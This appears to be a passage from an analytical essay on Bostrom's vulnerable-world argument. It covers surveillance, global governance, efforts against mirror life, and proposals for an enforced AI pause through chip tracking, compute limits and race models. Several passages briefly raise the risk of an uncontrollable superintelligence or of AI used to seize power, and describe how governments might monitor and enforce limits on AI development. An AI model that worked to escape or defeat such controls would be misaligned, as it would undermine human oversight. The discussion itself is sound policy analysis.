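Whether the early project is safer depends on how likely the crisis is. If there is a 20% chance that a crisis will lead a government to build a surveillance system in haste, and a 50% chance that such a system would end in lasting tyranny, then waiting carries a 10% risk of tyranny. By this measure, an early project that fully replaced the hasty one would be safer only if its own risk were below 10%. These numbers are invented, and Bostrom gives none. He adds that even a net increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting for protection against Type-1 threats.

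Nielsen asks whether people could develop "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, not with a mathematical proof. He is surprised that companies such as Apple, which knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, have done relatively little harm to individuals. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, so he thinks there are many untried ways to improve them. This is a research proposal rather than a working safeguard, and a company like Apple has less power over its customers than a police force has over citizens.

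### Whether the routes face the same test

Bostrom arrives at policing and global governance by eliminating the alternatives, but he tests the options differently. He rejects a general halt to technological development partly because it is "hardly realistic", but says he will say little about the difficulties of near-perfect policing and strong global governance. He mostly asks what these two would achieve once they existed, rather than whether people could bring them about.

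If each of the 8,000 or more people in Bostrom's estimate of the apocalyptic residual made one independent attempt to devastate civilization, the police would have to stop more than 99.99% of attempts to have even a 50% chance of stopping them all. Every state would need this ability, but Bostrom notes that many still struggle to subdue organized crime.

Bostrom has some grounds for thinking policing more realistic than a general halt to technological development. Surveillance technology is improving quickly, and the police would only have to prevent acts that almost everybody condemns, while a halt would forbid the ordinary work of scientists and engineers everywhere. He has much weaker grounds for thinking the same of global governance. He sees a much faster and more robust trend towards state surveillance than towards effective global governance. He uses the failure of nuclear disarmament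 to show that the world cannot count on a last-minute treaty, but the same failure makes it hard to expect a reliable global authority in advance.

Restriction also overlaps with global governance, because Bostrom wants global governance to include the power to regulate races to develop potential black balls. An authority with that power could enforce a ban on a dangerous field. Targeted restriction therefore looks weaker in his argument than it would if he judged it together with the enforcement he assumes elsewhere. A general halt would still be extremely harmful, however well a world authority enforced it.

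Bostrom also rejects secrecy, material controls, deterrence and caution because none of them is a general solution. Yet policing and governance together would stabilize only "most vulnerabilities". How much the difference in coverage matters depends on how many black balls there are. In the following invented example, a package of targeted measures neutralizes half of all black balls, strong policing and governance neutralize 95%, and each ball is independent of the others.

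| Black balls drawn | Chance of devastation with targeted measures | Chance of devastation with strong policing and governance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | about 97% | about 23% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | about 64% |

Nobody knows how many black balls the urn holds. If it holds many, targeted measures soon fail and even the stronger system probably fails eventually. If it holds only one, targeted measures halve the risk without creating a world government. Bostrom accepts that it may be prudent to begin with partial measures, and the objection does not refute his claim that they cannot provide general protection. But a partial measure can still be worth having, and it may be the better choice if the general one carries a large enough risk of tyranny.

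### Mirror life

A current attempt to prevent the creation of mirror organisms, which do not yet exist, offers some evidence about partial measures. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things mostly use only one. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize molecules largely by their shape, so one fear is that they would fail to detect mirror bacteria.

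In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Science* that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that this would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, reports that the international scientific community has since taken up the question. The synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* in 2025 that nearly everyone agreed that creating mirror life was "a very, very bad idea" (quoted in Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

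That agreement among scientists is not a binding ban. In June 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) described scientists who were still pushing to ban the research or at least restrict it heavily. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), from the research organization RAND, explained the basic science for officials who might be new to the subject and put the possible development of mirror life ten to 30 years away.

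The case supports Ćirković's belief that experts can sometimes identify a dangerous technology well before anyone can build it. It also suggests that scientists can agree to give up one narrow goal without giving up invention in general. But Ireland reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than it might seem. Mirror-image molecules could lead to more effective medicines, so in Bostrom's amended urn they are a white ball tied to a possible black one. Scientists therefore have to decide where useful chemistry ends and work towards a mirror organism begins.

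The recommendation could allow ten years or more to develop defences and negotiate enforceable rules. Scientists give up little by following it while nobody can make a mirror bacterium. It will be harder to sustain once several laboratories can make one. If the work became easy enough for a small group to do in secret, a single group that ignored the recommendation could defeat its purpose.

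## Whether an AI pause escapes the argument

An AI pause is a deliberate halt to, or limit on, developing or deploying more capable AI. Bostrom's 2019 paper does not discuss one, but its nuclear scenario "Castle Bravissimo" raises the same problem. In it, the leaders of the Manhattan Project know of a 1% chance that a nuclear test will ignite the atmosphere, and they would need another ten years of study to find out whether it would. They would presumably want humanity to wait at least that long. But Hitler might not stop for a 1% risk, so they might decide to test the bomb before Germany could.

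In a note, Bostrom applies this reasoning to the race to build superintelligence, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI too early and giving up its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. If only one developer holds back, it may achieve nothing, so a pause would have to bind its rivals too.

### Restriction or governance

Depending on who pauses, an AI pause can be a targeted restriction, which Bostrom considers worthwhile but insufficient, or a use of the global governance he wants, which would be strong enough to "regulate development races". A company that stops voluntarily is only practising restriction. If an international body can make every developer stop, and can check that they have, the pause relies on the kind of governance that Bostrom says the world lacks. In either case, the time gained helps only if researchers make AI safer in the meantime.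 A pause avoids his objection to halting all technology because it stops work in only one field, but it still needs one of his two remedies.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI development. They think even people who see no present need for a halt should want the option. The Off Switch resembles Bostrom's suggestion of building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but it is much narrower. Inspectors who track AI chips would not notice somebody making a pathogen, so an AI pause could succeed completely and still leave civilization exposed to other black balls.

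### Chips, glass and batteries

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what an enforced pause might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone building superintelligence until developers could do it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

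The agreement would limit how much computation developers can use to train AI, measured in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. It would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This is a strict limit, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models.

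To enforce the limit, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Anybody with more computing power than 16 H100s (common AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden data centres by studying power consumption and supply records. A country that defied the agreement would face sanctions and, if those failed, attempts to disrupt its AI projects.

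In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, controls on materials fail because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Frontier AI still requires thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Writing in a personal capacity in 2026, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, pointed out that their supply depends on a few companies, such as ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and TSMC, which makes the chips. In this respect AI is closer to a real nuclear weapon, which needs scarce uranium or plutonium, than to Bostrom's imaginary one.

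The resemblance may not last, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 FLOP a little over four years from now, and nobody would be monitoring it. Eventually a home computer might be enough to train it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was by itself equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

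The draft agreement therefore restricts research as well as chips. Its drafters think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers and encourage whistleblowers, but still allow work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. This is far less intrusive than watching everybody on Earth, but it resembles the ban on nuclear physics in the "easy nukes" scenario, where some of the expelled researchers work out the secret for themselves.

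### Whether a long pause needs a police state

Some opponents of an indefinite pause think it would eventually require something like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even a ban that raised hardware costs by 1,000% might delay AI by only about a decade. Much algorithmic progress comes from small experiments and published ideas, and stopping it would mean policing what most people regard as free speech. The policing would have to cover every country, because any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. Governments have failed to eliminate even tax havens, though a country gains much less from being one than it could from breaking an AI ban.

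The usual reply is that governments have held back other technologies for decades without creating a dystopia. For about 35 years, American companies started no nuclear power plants that they later finished, largely because regulation had made the plants uneconomical, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Restrictions have also held back the cloning and genetic modification of people. Innovation tends to cluster in a few places, and it does not always move abroad when a government suppresses it. If a pause drove money and talent out of AI, algorithms would also improve more slowly.

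These examples show that a long halt in one field need not ruin a society. They are weaker evidence that a halt would hold against a determined state. A nuclear plant is hard to hide, and human cloning offers no economic or military advantage comparable to AI's. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and kept developing them in secret. A single violation of that kind could defeat the purpose of an AI pause.

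Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the powers in their agreement, but they think the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. It is fair to compare these dangers, but the comparison assumes that developers could control the system. If they could not, the main danger would be the system itself.

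Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably restrain AI development for several years, and that the hard questions are practical. To be confident that no rival country was secretly improving its algorithms, governments would need surveillance that he finds much more frightening than chip monitoring. If algorithms kept improving at recent rates, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years. He still expects that a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous developments for at least a few years by controlling chips, and that these would be the most valuable years for safety research.

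He also points out that a pause could be difficult to end. A national regulator can approve a company's AI without building any itself, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. An international body would have to examine the secret methods of rival states, and its staff might pass them on. States could avoid this risk by sharing everything or by merging their projects, but a merged project would concentrate a lot of power.

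### Whether rivals would agree to stop

Carlsmith gives an example in which a country's better choice depends on whether its rival is racing. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, the common description of the race, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has reason to rush too. If the rival is waiting, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, so the country may prefer to wait. It can be stable for both to rush or for both to wait, and each side's expectations about the other help decide which happens.

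"Castle Bravissimo" could have worked out this way. Bostrom mentions in a note that, according to the German armaments minister Albert Speer, Werner Heisenberg discussed the possibility of a runaway chain reaction with Hitler. This may have made Hitler less enthusiastic about the bomb.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to reach superintelligence first, but if it does, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. The model uses these quantities:

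- *C* is the cost of the catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. At 0 the loser does as well as the winner, and at 1 the loser gets nothing.
- *σ* is uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead in capability determines who wins.
- *p* is a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice.

If its rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing when

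*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × (1 − *p*) − 1.

If its rival races, the condition is

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1) × (1 − *p*) − 1.

For two evenly matched states, the formulas give the following thresholds.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Lowest *C* for pausing if the rival pauses | Lowest *C* for pausing if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
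| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they rate a catastrophe as less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If they rate it as more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause. Between those values, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. A smaller prize or a less predictable winner makes a pause easier to sustain. A large gap between the states can make it harder, because the leader may want to pause while the laggard sees racing as its only chance to overtake.

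The model shows that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, but it assumes much of what a real pause would have to achieve. It assumes that a state that pauses faces no risk of catastrophe from its own AI and can still reach superintelligence first, and it leaves out cheating. As evidence that governments are becoming more worried, Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, new AI safety institutes, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence doesn't show how American or Chinese leaders weigh a catastrophe against winning, and Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

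### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human aims might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

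His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that they would have about 1,400 if everybody kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

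The threshold depends heavily on the assumption of 1,400-year lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Bostrom also doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk when people could wait and reduce it.

His next model allows for waiting. It assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people continue to die of other causes. For an initial risk of 50% and no discounting of future years, his formula gives these results.

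| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | about 9.4 years | about 19% |
| 50% | about 3.9 years | about 3% |
| 90% | about 1.7 years | about 1% |

Waiting causes more deaths than it prevents when progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough when progress is very fast. In the second row, going ahead comes out better even with a 19% chance of killing everyone, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of values.

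Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system with roughly human-level general ability, because they can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. In his more elaborate models, the best course is therefore often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

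Scher and colleagues had already argued against waiting to pause, because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will acquire dangerous abilities. Once developers have trained such a system, running it could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Bostrom's late pause would gain the most useful research time, but only if developers recognize the right moment and can contain the system while they study it.

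Carlsmith objects that ignoring future people in this context is "a morally glaring omission". He estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year and puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at around 0.1%. On these figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks delay could easily achieve this for at least a few years. Bostrom notes that very long delays can in theory be best for someone who gives full weight to future generations.

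### Who imposes the pause

Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement powers and ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt the military. That would move AI work into secret programmes and increase the risk that somebody uses AI to seize power.

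An international prohibition could close that loophole, but Bostrom sees risks in both strict and loose enforcement. A strictly enforced system could become totalitarian or turn a temporary pause into a permanent ban, because there would be nowhere left to continue the work. With loose enforcement, development continues in secret and in the least cooperative countries. He considers limited agreements more promising, such as the United States and China temporarily suspending large training runs while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

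As in 2019, Bostrom thinks that delay is valuable only for what people do with it, and that restraint by one side can give a less careful rival the advantage. His fear of a permanent ban also recalls his earlier objection to permanent stagnation. But in 2026 he counts the harms of strong governance, which he deliberately said almost nothing about in 2019, among the reasons a pause might backfire.

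The two papers also address different questions. In 2019 Bostrom asked how civilization could survive inventions that nobody has foreseen. In 2026 he asks when to launch one particular invention, which might kill everyone or might help protect people from other dangers, including new bioweapons. A pause would postpone that protection too. The papers also rest on different values, though Bostrom anticipated the later view in his 2019 note on the "bleeding world hypothesis", his name for the possibility that delay itself does great harm. Someone who cares mainly about later generations could therefore accept his 2019 argument and still want a much longer pause than is optimal in his 2026 models.

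Governments are discussing much weaker commitments than a pause. Roussel and colleagues recount that twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI in November 2023, and that by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*).
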